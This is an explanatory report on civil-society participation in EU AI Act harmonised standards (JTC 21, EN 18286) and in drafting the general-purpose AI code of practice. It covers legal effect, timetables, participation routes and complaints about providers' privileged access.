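# Civil-society participation in EU AI standards and the general-purpose AI code of practice

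## AI standards, the code of practice and their legal force

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, places detailed duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The Act states what providers must achieve but leaves much of the detail on how to achieve it to other texts. For high-risk systems, that detail is to come from technical standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. For general-purpose models, it comes from a code of practice, which a group of Commission-appointed experts finished in July 2025. No parliament voted on either text.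 Consumer associations, trade unions, environmental organisations and rights groups have tried to influence both because the detail determines much of what the law will mean in practice.

### From the Act to a standard

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (the Act's Annex I), or because it serves one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples of the second kind. Articles 9 to 15 require providers of either kind to manage risks, look after the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs and inform the organisations that use it. Providers must also make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and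 cybersecurity, for which the Act sets no numerical threshold.

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting "essential requirements" in law and leaving standards bodies to work out how products such as toys and lifts can meet them. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights, where engineers have much less established practice to turn into standards.

The process begins with a standardisation request, a formal order from the Commission that a standards organisation may decline. The Commission sent its first request for AI in May 2023, before the Act's text was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission then repealed the request and issued a new one, the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), on 23 June 2025. The new request follows the adopted law and set a deadline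 of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated by its research service in October 2026.

The 2025 request covers ten areas: risk management, dataset quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies). None concerns energy use, even though Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to also request deliverables on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems consume.

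The request also sets definitions that the drafters must follow. "Risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. "Accuracy" means the system's ability to do the task for which its provider designed it, which is broader than statistical accuracy. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include the newest research. For civil society, it also matters that CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and report to the European Commission every three months on how they have helped small firms and "societal stakeholders" to take part effectively.

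JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts usually join through their national standards body, which is their country's member of CEN or CENELEC. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause addresses which legal requirement.

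Citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows a cited standard receives a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to those requirements, so the provider must still prove that it complies with any requirement the standard omits. Standards are voluntary, but a company that chooses its own method must build and defend its whole case for compliance, which few small firms will want to do. Following a standard can therefore become the usual way to comply with the law.

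So far the Commission has cited one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. If standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this only if the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, ignored part of the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. In addition, the Official Journal must contain no citation covering the relevant requirements, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable period. The fundamental-rights ground gives civil-society groups a legal argument against a weak standard, but only until the standard is cited in the Official Journal, after which they need another route.

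### Why a technical choice decides how far a right reaches

Article 10(2) requires the provider of software that sorts job applications, for example, to examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The Act does not specify which of the several available formulas for measuring bias the provider should use.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. By the employer's criteria, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 40 of the qualified men, 24 of the qualified women and nobody else. One common test compares the success rates of qualified applicants:

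- men: 40 / 50 = 80%
- women: 24 / 30 = 80%

On that test the software treats both groups alike. Another common test compares the success rates of all applicants:

- men: 40 / 100 = 40%
- women: 24 / 100 = 24%

Here women are shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of men, well below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Tuning the software will not reconcile the two results. As long as it shortlists only qualified people, at the same rate *q* for each sex, the ratio is 30*q* / 50*q*, which is 0.6 for any *q*.

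Which test is better depends on why fewer women count as qualified. If the criteria reflect real requirements of the job, the first test looks reasonable. If the provider derived them from the ratings of past managers who undervalued women, a system can pass the first test while reproducing that bias. Choosing between the tests involves a judgment about what equal treatment requires, which a statistician cannot make alone and to which people who know how discrimination works in hiring can contribute.

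Someone also has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and whether to look at combinations such as older women. Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which has special protection under EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers process such data only where bias detection strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

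A standard could prescribe one test and a threshold, or it could require the provider to choose a test, record the reasons and keep the file. The second kind is easier to agree on and suits more products, but it leaves the decision about equal treatment to the provider. Once the Commission cites either kind of standard, an authority that suspects bias starts by presuming that the provider complied. A rejected applicant can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

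### The code of practice

General-purpose AI models have no harmonised standards yet. Article 40 of the AI Act allows for them, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, as the European Parliament noted. Until they exist, the code of practice under Article 56 serves in their place.

The code addresses providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, concern all providers. The third, Safety and Security, concerns only the few whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

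Commitment 8 shows how detailed the code is. It requires a provider to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist for allocating the roles.

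Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, are binding, and a company that refuses to sign must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the code that the code creates no new obligations. Supervision is simpler for signatories because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, concentrates on whether they keep to the code. The AI Office also undertook, for the year to 2 August 2026, to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

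Signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. In the Omnibus, the European Union described codes as having "limited legal effect" and for that reason dropped the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act, a formal binding decision. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes the result. It keeps the power to impose common rules under Article 56, which it could have used if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. A provider that disliked the draft therefore could not assume that blocking it would mean having no common rules.

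The AI Act gives civil society different legal standing in the two processes. Under Article 40(3), participants in standardisation must seek "a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. Article 56(3), in the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Neither provision guarantees any group a place, and Article 56(3) does not mention balance.

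Access to the texts also differs. Standards bodies sell their documents. DIN (2026), the German national standards body, charges at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286, even though the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies the disclosure of harmonised standards. The code is free online. Its only official language is English, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that offers machine translations on its *Code of Practice Explorer* website.

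| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Experts in JTC 21, mostly sent by national standards bodies | Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity, once cited in the Official Journal | A recognised way to show compliance; no presumption |
| Who votes or decides | National standards bodies vote on the text; the Commission decides on citation | The experts settled the text; the Commission assesses its adequacy, with the AI Board's opinion |
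| Who may comment | Anyone, through a national standards body, at the public enquiry | Participants admitted by the AI Office after an open call |
| Free to read | Generally no; on sale from standards bodies | Yes, officially in English only |

### Who counts as civil society

Civil society here means organisations that represent people affected by AI or a public interest (consumers, workers, the environment, fundamental rights, public safety) and that neither sell AI nor speak for those who do. Universities and individual academics form a separate group, although some argue for the same things.

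The AI Act's recital on standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists small and medium-sized enterprises alongside consumer, environmental and social stakeholders as interests that deserve balanced representation. The EU funds one organisation for each: SBS for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. People in the field call the four the "Annex III organisations", after an annex to the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, not the AI Act's own Annex III. Like the other three, SBS has members that cannot spare staff for years of committee work. But its members are businesses, including some providers that the standards will bind, and they may well side with large companies against ANEC on the cost of compliance.

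Rightsholders, such as publishers, record companies and authors' societies, fall on the border between civil society and industry in the code. The European Commission (2024) put civil-society and rightsholder organisations in one category, apart from industry, in its call for participants. Rightsholders opposed model providers over copyright, and some of their organisations speak for individual artists with little bargaining power, but others represent large companies pursuing commercial claims. Counts of "civil society" that include small firms or rightsholders are therefore higher than counts that exclude them, and the two are easy to confuse. The Act's Advisory Forum, a stakeholder body that advises the Commission, uses a simpler division between commercial and non-commercial views. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum's members elected one co-chair for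 each in November 2026.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and in force from 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The legislators' main reasons included delays in setting up national authorities and the lateness of the supporting standards, which a private committee was slow to draft. People whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly will therefore wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

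The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus extended this, with some exceptions, to systems that another company in the same group builds on that model and to systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Uuk reported that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

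The delay has left groups time to influence the standards, since most of the requested texts were still in development in October 2026. More drafting will follow because the Omnibus obliges the Commission to request further deliverables for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws. As issued, the 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk rules apply.

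## How a civil-society group takes part in JTC 21

Five working groups do most of JTC 21's drafting. Working Group 1 advises on strategy and tries to keep the texts consistent with one another. Working Group 2 writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and Working Group 3 writes those on datasets and bias. Working Group 4 covers transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and Working Group 5 covers cybersecurity. Experts in these groups settle the wording by consensus, but only the national standards bodies vote on the result. A civil-society group can try to change either the text or its own country's position on it.

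### Four ways in

| Route | Who can use it | Main cost | What it opens | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III organisation | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS, and the experts they send | Staff time, largely covered by EU grants | Every committee and working group, their drafts, the right of Opinion | No |
| Liaison organisation | Outside organisations that apply and are accepted | Staff time and travel | Drafts for comment, plenary meetings | No |
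| National delegation | Anyone whom a national standards body admits to its committee | A membership fee in some countries; time for national and European meetings | The national committee; also the working groups, if the body nominates the expert | Indirectly, through the country's vote |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country | Time to read and comment; in some countries, the price of the draft | The draft only | No |

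The Annex III organisations don't need anyone's permission to take part. They may join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts with the same rights as the other experts, according to ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025), a report to which CEN and CENELEC contributed. A national trade union or consumer association that cannot spare anyone for committee work can pass its comments to ETUC or ANEC. Taking part requires considerable time, even for the four Annex III organisations. JTC 21 held its 11th plenary in May 2025 and its 13th in November, each four days long, and the working groups meet between plenaries.

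Other organisations must apply for liaison status, which suits a European or international network better than a local charity. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counted 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 in late 2025, a figure that isn't limited to civil-society groups. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists the Annex III organisations as "partners". Its list of liaison organisations includes the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Nolefa, an EU pilot project preparing a facility for testing AI products.

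The national route is the only one that leads to a vote. A group joins its national standards body's "mirror committee", which follows the work of JTC 21, and the body may then nominate the group's expert to a European working group. The mirror committee's members agree on a national position, and the body votes accordingly. A prepared expert can have significant influence in the committee, especially in a small country where few other members have read the draft closely. How easily a group can join depends on the country. According to a review of national bodies quoted by ECOS, 57% permanently include small firms and societal stakeholders in their governing or advisory structures, while 27% have no such arrangement.

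Public enquiry is the least demanding way for a group to take part. People may comment without belonging to their national standards body, as the December 2025 edition of ETUC's newsletter explains, but the deadline varies by country and can fall before or after the European one. The European enquiry on the quality-management standard closed on 22 January 2026, but in Germany DIN published its bilingual draft on 20 February and took comments until 20 April, so anyone who relied on the German deadline missed the European ballot.

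National bodies also filter comments. In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides presented to the member states, the JTC 21 secretariat asked national bodies to make sure that comments "reflect national consensus and are of high quality". An objection from a single NGO may therefore never get past the national level, which is a good reason to join the mirror committee before the enquiry opens.

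### The right of Opinion

An Annex III organisation that objects to a draft can file a formal Opinion. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had this right since January 2017 and SBS since September 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*. An organisation can file an Opinion during the public enquiry and again during the Formal Vote, when the national bodies decide on the final draft. It fills in a template with its view of the draft, its involvement in the work and any comments it has already made. It uploads the template to the national bodies' voting platform, where they can read it until the ballot closes.

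The Opinion does not count in the ballot. The committee must consider it together with the comments after an enquiry, or at the first opportunity after a Formal Vote, which is usually its next meeting. The committee then decides what to do about it. An Opinion cannot amend the text, so an organisation that wants different wording must also submit an ordinary comment. The Technical Board, which oversees the whole CEN and CENELEC programme, receives a register of Opinions once a year. Under an older set of CEN-CENELEC rules, the board received the register at every meeting.

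The Opinion is therefore a signal to voters, and it has an effect only if some of them act on it. An unfavourable Opinion helps ANEC most, for example, when consumer representatives in several mirror committees already know about it and can raise it before their countries vote.

### One standard from proposal to publication

EN 18286, the quality-management standard, is the only requested AI standard to have completed the process. It sets out the procedures a provider needs to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act. An international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when JTC 21 began work on the subject. The European Commission concluded that it was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's, so JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

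A standard starts as a *new work item proposal*, which gives a title and a scope. Those who approve the proposal can attach comments, which the committee then has to resolve. The standard is easiest to influence at this stage because nobody has a text to defend yet.

The working group then writes a working draft and sends a committee draft to ballot once the text is mature enough. Working Group 2 had reached this stage with EN 18286 by May 2025, and its members agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October. Comments at these stages can still change almost anything within the scope, but only people inside the process see the drafts.

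Drafters deal with comments one at a time. Each commenter uses a standard form to give the clause, the proposed change and the reason for it, and the group accepts the proposal, rejects it or agrees on a compromise. Participants can then submit a "reconsideration request" if they want the outcome reviewed. In late 2025 Working Group 2 was finishing its review of more than 400 of these requests on the risk-management draft alone. If an organisation's expert is absent from these meetings, it depends on others to defend its comment.

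European Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. They had already returned the cybersecurity draft with a list of improvements, and the drafters were rewriting much of it. A civil-society group that believes a draft falls short of the Act can therefore also tell the Commission's AI Office before the enquiry, when the drafters have a strong incentive to satisfy the Commission.

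The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, and national bodies had twelve weeks to vote and send comments. Under the normal procedure, the enquiry is the last good chance to change the substance. The working group then resolves the comments, and the national bodies accept or reject the final draft in the Formal Vote. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Ratification and publication followed in the summer, and the Commission cited the standard in October.

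After a standard is cited, a civil-society group's only remaining remedy is to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to lodge a formal objection that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The measures of autumn 2025

The Technical Board intervened twice within three weeks in autumn 2025, months after the original deadline of April 2025 had passed. On 30 September it suspended new proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to the November 2025 edition of ETUC's newsletter, the suspension lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.

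At its meeting of 14 to 16 October, the board went further and allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. It also asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". The board wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and reports that the two bodies had consulted the Annex III organisations.

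Leaders of several AI standards objected within days. Their letter, summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), argued that giving the texts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS, in *Speed vs Safety* (2025), noted that the accelerated drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects experts found hardest to agree on. Equality and consumer groups also have most to contribute on these subjects.

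The Commission supported the board and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. ETUC reported the measures in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* without criticising them. Its newsletter recorded that "some experts" in the working groups had concerns. JTC 21's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took those concerns into account.

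For civil society, the option to skip the Formal Vote was the more serious of the October measures. With the small drafting group, fewer people wrote the text, but the working groups and the public could still comment on it. If JTC 21 skips the Formal Vote, however, CEN and CENELEC leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard, so the first version could bring a presumption of conformity despite known defects. Annex III organisations would also lose their second chance to file an Opinion. A group with a serious objection should therefore press its national body to vote against the draft at enquiry, because a comment submitted with a positive vote may not change the standard for years.

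EN 18286 still seems to have had a Formal Vote, so the shortcut was not tried on the first standard. The hurry also made enquiries overlap. In December 2025, JTC 21 planned to open enquiries on both parts of the trustworthiness framework and on conformity assessment in January and February 2026. Enquiries on logging and on ISO/IEC 42001 were to close in the same weeks. The committee had also set strict time limits for resolving comments. A company can assign a different specialist to each draft, but an organisation with one or two experts has to choose which drafts to work on.

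In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up standard-setting more generally, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Who took which route

The four Annex III organisations differed widely in how active they were, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

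ANEC participates most widely, with experts in every working group. It was involved in EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In early 2025, it set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries, with money from a foundation-backed fund. The task force trains its members to join their national mirror committees and helps draft comments for them to use there. ANEC can therefore argue for a change in the working group while its allies prepare national positions on the same point, which partly makes up for its lack of a vote.

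ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and takes part in technical discussions in several working groups. SBS convenes Working Group 2, which is drafting three of the main requested standards. A convenor organises the work and seeks agreement, which brings influence but leaves less room to campaign for its own members. SBS represents small businesses, so its post does not count as civil-society leadership in the narrower sense.

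ECOS has mostly monitored the work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission's request does not cover energy use, so the standards that will carry legal force give an environmental organisation little to work on. In autumn 2025, JTC 21 approved a separate project on metrics for the environmental impact of AI, and ECOS has the right to join it at any time.

Other participants include 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, which the Commission named as active. Equinet is the European network of equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. Its members are not civil society in the usual sense, but they bring knowledge that the committee needs. Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. ETUC's newsletter also recorded ForHumanity, which develops audit criteria for AI, at the Copenhagen plenary. SaferAI, a non-profit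 that works on AI risk management, came as part of a national delegation.

### The Inclusiveness task group

SBS and ETUC proposed a task group on inclusiveness, and JTC 21 created it in January 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization 'Inclusiveness' Newsletter* presents the group as a response to the Commission's standardisation request, but the Commission dates that request to four months after the group was created. The group began in Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1 because inclusiveness concerns the whole committee. An ETUC representative has always chaired it, and an ANEC representative has since become co-chair. SBS, other civil-society organisations, a few people from industry and the Commission attend its monthly meetings.

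The group writes recommendations and does not draft a standard of its own. Its members' aim, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, is for all interested parties to take part effectively and for the committee to duly consider their views. They planned to propose performance indicators that each working group could use to check its own practice. In 2025 they surveyed JTC 21's participants and then proposed improvements.

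Its best-known product is the newsletter, which began in January 2024 and reached its twelfth edition in December 2025. Subscriptions grew from just over 100 in 2024 to about 500 by the time CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman's questions. The newsletter is the most practical way for an outsider to learn which drafts are coming and when an enquiry closes. It cannot reproduce the drafts under the committee's confidentiality rules, so readers who want more detail have to ask their national standards body.

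On 22 April 2025 the group also held an invitation-only workshop with the AI Standards Hub, a British programme. The editors of the risk-management standard explained its structure to civil-society organisations and heard their views. The workshop took place shortly before the committee draft went to ballot, when the editors could still use suggestions. Working Group 2 had the final say on any changes, since the task group has no power over the drafts.

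### How participation fails

A group that first sees a standard at public enquiry is commenting on a draft whose scope the committee fixed long before. For example, ETUC's newsletter describes the planned standard on bias as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". An equality organisation might want to start from the harm to a rejected job applicant, whether or not the provider regards the pattern as unwanted. That is an objection to the scope, and drafters who are resolving hundreds of comments against a deadline will be reluctant to reopen it. Proposing a separate standard won't help for now, because new proposals that lack a direct link to the Commission's request are suspended.

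A working group can also drop material earlier. Working Group 2 set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks so it could finish the risk-management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Anyone who had worked on the catalogue had to start again in a different project.

Important decisions have sometimes been made outside Europe, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements that let them adopt standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC as European ones. Eight of the eleven documents JTC 21 had published by May 2025 came from ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC also leads the work on logging, one of the subjects in the Commission's request. In such cases the Annex III organisations can comment during the European enquiry, but they cannot attend the ISO/IEC meetings that resolve the comments, and they have no right of Opinion there. To take part directly, they must apply to each international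 committee separately, and its national members vote on the application. Some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS. Others have taken so long over an application that the organisation risked missing the stage at which it wanted to comment.

An international standard does not automatically become a European one. For example, the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. A group that expects a standard to come from ISO/IEC is still better off joining the national committee that follows the international work, years before the European enquiry.

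Many comments fail because they describe a problem and leave the solution to the drafters. Suppose a draft says that the provider "should consider suitable fairness measures". If an organisation replies that this is too weak, the working group can agree in principle and change nothing. The organisation would do better to propose a sentence:

> The provider shall measure the selection rate for each group and, where the rates differ, record the reason and any corrective action.

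In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the proposed change from "should" to "shall" would turn advice into something an auditor can check. The drafters may still reject the change, but they have to decide on specific wording.

It also helps to know the Commission's review checklist, under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible by others. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A demand that every provider employ a trained ethicist would therefore probably fail, however well drafted, while a demand that providers test a hiring system separately for older women could pass.

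Finally, many organisations depend on one expert. ECOS points out that companies treat the hours their experts spend on standards as an investment, because the result helps them sell products. A non-profit earns nothing from a standard and usually needs outside money to take part. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and the citation of EN 18286, longer than many project grants last. If the only expert leaves during that time, the organisation loses the history of every compromise, and a successor cannot reconstruct it from public records. AFNOR, the French standards body, is preparing training materials for new members of JTC 21, which should help a replacement catch up faster, but they will not cover why the working group rejected a particular clause or which national delegations had been willing to support it.

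## How civil society took part in drafting the code of practice

Civil-society groups could join the drafting of the code more easily than they could join JTC 21. They applied directly to the AI Office, paid no membership fee, attended meetings online and could read each draft for free. However, they had no vote, and model providers had extra meetings with the drafters. Those meetings became a central complaint of civil-society participants.

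### From consultation to publication

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants. Anyone could answer the consultation's questions and attach further material. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and the chairs were to base the first draft on them. At this stage, a group could influence the text without committing to months of meetings.

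Groups needed the European AI Office's approval to take part in the later drafting. The office's *Call for Expression of Interest* required organisations to appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that lobby its institutions, and to provide evidence that they were eligible. Groups had less than four weeks to apply, during the summer holidays, before applications closed on 25 August. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary on 30 September.

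The AI Office split the plenary into four working groups on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, mitigating those risks technically, and managing risk inside companies. Participants could join as many groups as they liked, but the AI Office expected them to follow each one they joined actively.

The AI Office also chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. They wrote the drafts and decided which comments to use. Participants did not vote on the text. Unlike in JTC 21, they were also not entitled to a decision on each comment, so a group had to compare successive drafts to see whether its proposal was included.

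| Stage | What all admitted participants could do | Extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft, autumn 2024 | Attend the kick-off plenary on 30 September | Model providers: workshop with the chairs on 23 October |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Attend working-group meetings the following week; send written comments | Model providers: a further workshop |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Answer a survey by 15 January; attend working-group meetings in the week of 13 January and a summary plenary on 27 January | Model providers: workshops in the week of 20 January |
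| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Send written comments by 30 March; attend working-group meetings in the week of 17 March and a summary plenary on 28 March | Model providers: workshops in the week of 24 March. Civil society: workshop on 24 March |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Attend a closing event on 3 July | Model providers: workshop on 2 July |

Most of these dates come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page with the timetable as of March 2025. The early July dates come from a timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and the date of the first draft comes from a Commission release that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished.

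The AI Office had planned two weeks for written comments on each draft. Participants had 27 days for the second draft, but those days included Christmas and New Year, and the text was twice as long as the first, according to Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The deadline also fell in the same week as the working-group meetings, so some participants may have had to finish their comments before hearing the discussion.

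Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs published an executive summary and an interactive website with it. These made the text easier to comment on, but the draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, so small organisations could not set time aside for it.

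The number of comments fell as the process went on. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher who requested the documents through the website AsktheEU, gave approximate figures after the Commission listed what it held. The first draft received 354 feedback forms. The second received 229 general forms and 150 on the assessment of systemic risk, and the third received 158 and 107. Both kinds of form fell by about 30% between the second and third drafts. The shorter deadline may explain this, or some participants may have been too tired or discouraged to continue. The figures do not separate companies from civil society, so it is unclear which groups dropped out.

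Participants could also send the AI Office comments on two related documents. The office accepted their comments on the template for the public summary of training data, which mattered greatly to authors and publishers, until 31 January 2025. In April and May, it held a public consultation on guidelines defining which models and companies the rules cover.

After 30 March, the chairs finished the code without publishing a fourth draft for comment, and they missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. The European Commission received the final version on 10 July, as it announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). For more than three months, most participants could not see how the text was changing. The Commission later counted over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops for the whole process.

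### What a participant could do in a meeting

The fullest account of the meetings is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 with the German group LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics. They based the investigation on interviews with insiders and on companies' lobbying papers. Some sources are anonymous, but those who described the meetings in most detail gave their names.

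Participants sent questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that let others vote for the questions they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said there was no chat function and that people could react to a speaker only with emojis. Participants could not unmute themselves. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

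The AI Office had to ration speaking time in an online meeting with hundreds of people, but voting on questions favours concerns that many participants share. A children's organisation with a precise question about one measure would probably lose to a general question about copyright, which dozens of publishers and authors' societies could support. It could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing with allies to vote for each other's questions, but only if it knew who they were. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards.

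Written comments were therefore the most dependable way to make a detailed argument. They also took the most work, and many civil-society organisations had only one or two people to follow the process. These organisations could not cover four working groups properly, so each had to choose the chapter where it had most to offer.

Some groups also applied pressure outside the formal drafting process. Several signed 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), which objected to the treatment of systemic risks in the third draft. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process in protest. Others considered leaving but stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them, even though their presence lent legitimacy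 to a process they distrusted.

### The separate workshops for model providers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that model providers had "structural advantages" because they could discuss the code with its authors in meetings closed to everyone else. The AI Office's documents confirm that it held such meetings. In its July 2024 call, the office promised providers workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, "in addition to their Plenary participation".

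The first workshop for providers took place on 23 October 2024, before a draft existed. The chairs planned to ask guiding questions, for instance about the providers' consultation responses, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024). In January the providers met the chairs in the week after written comments closed, so they could discuss the second draft after other participants had sent in their views. The two campaign groups reported a list of invitees that included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European developers such as Mistral AI.

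Civil society had one workshop in the last round of comments, on 24 March 2025. Van der Geest recalled that the organisers told participants only minor changes were still possible. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's consumer associations, partly supports this account in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), which acknowledged that there was little room for substantial changes in the final version. BEUC also thanked the chairs for the workshop and praised their "openness and constructive approach". Both accounts can be right, since this praise was for how the chairs treated people and van der Geest's objection was to the workshop's timing.

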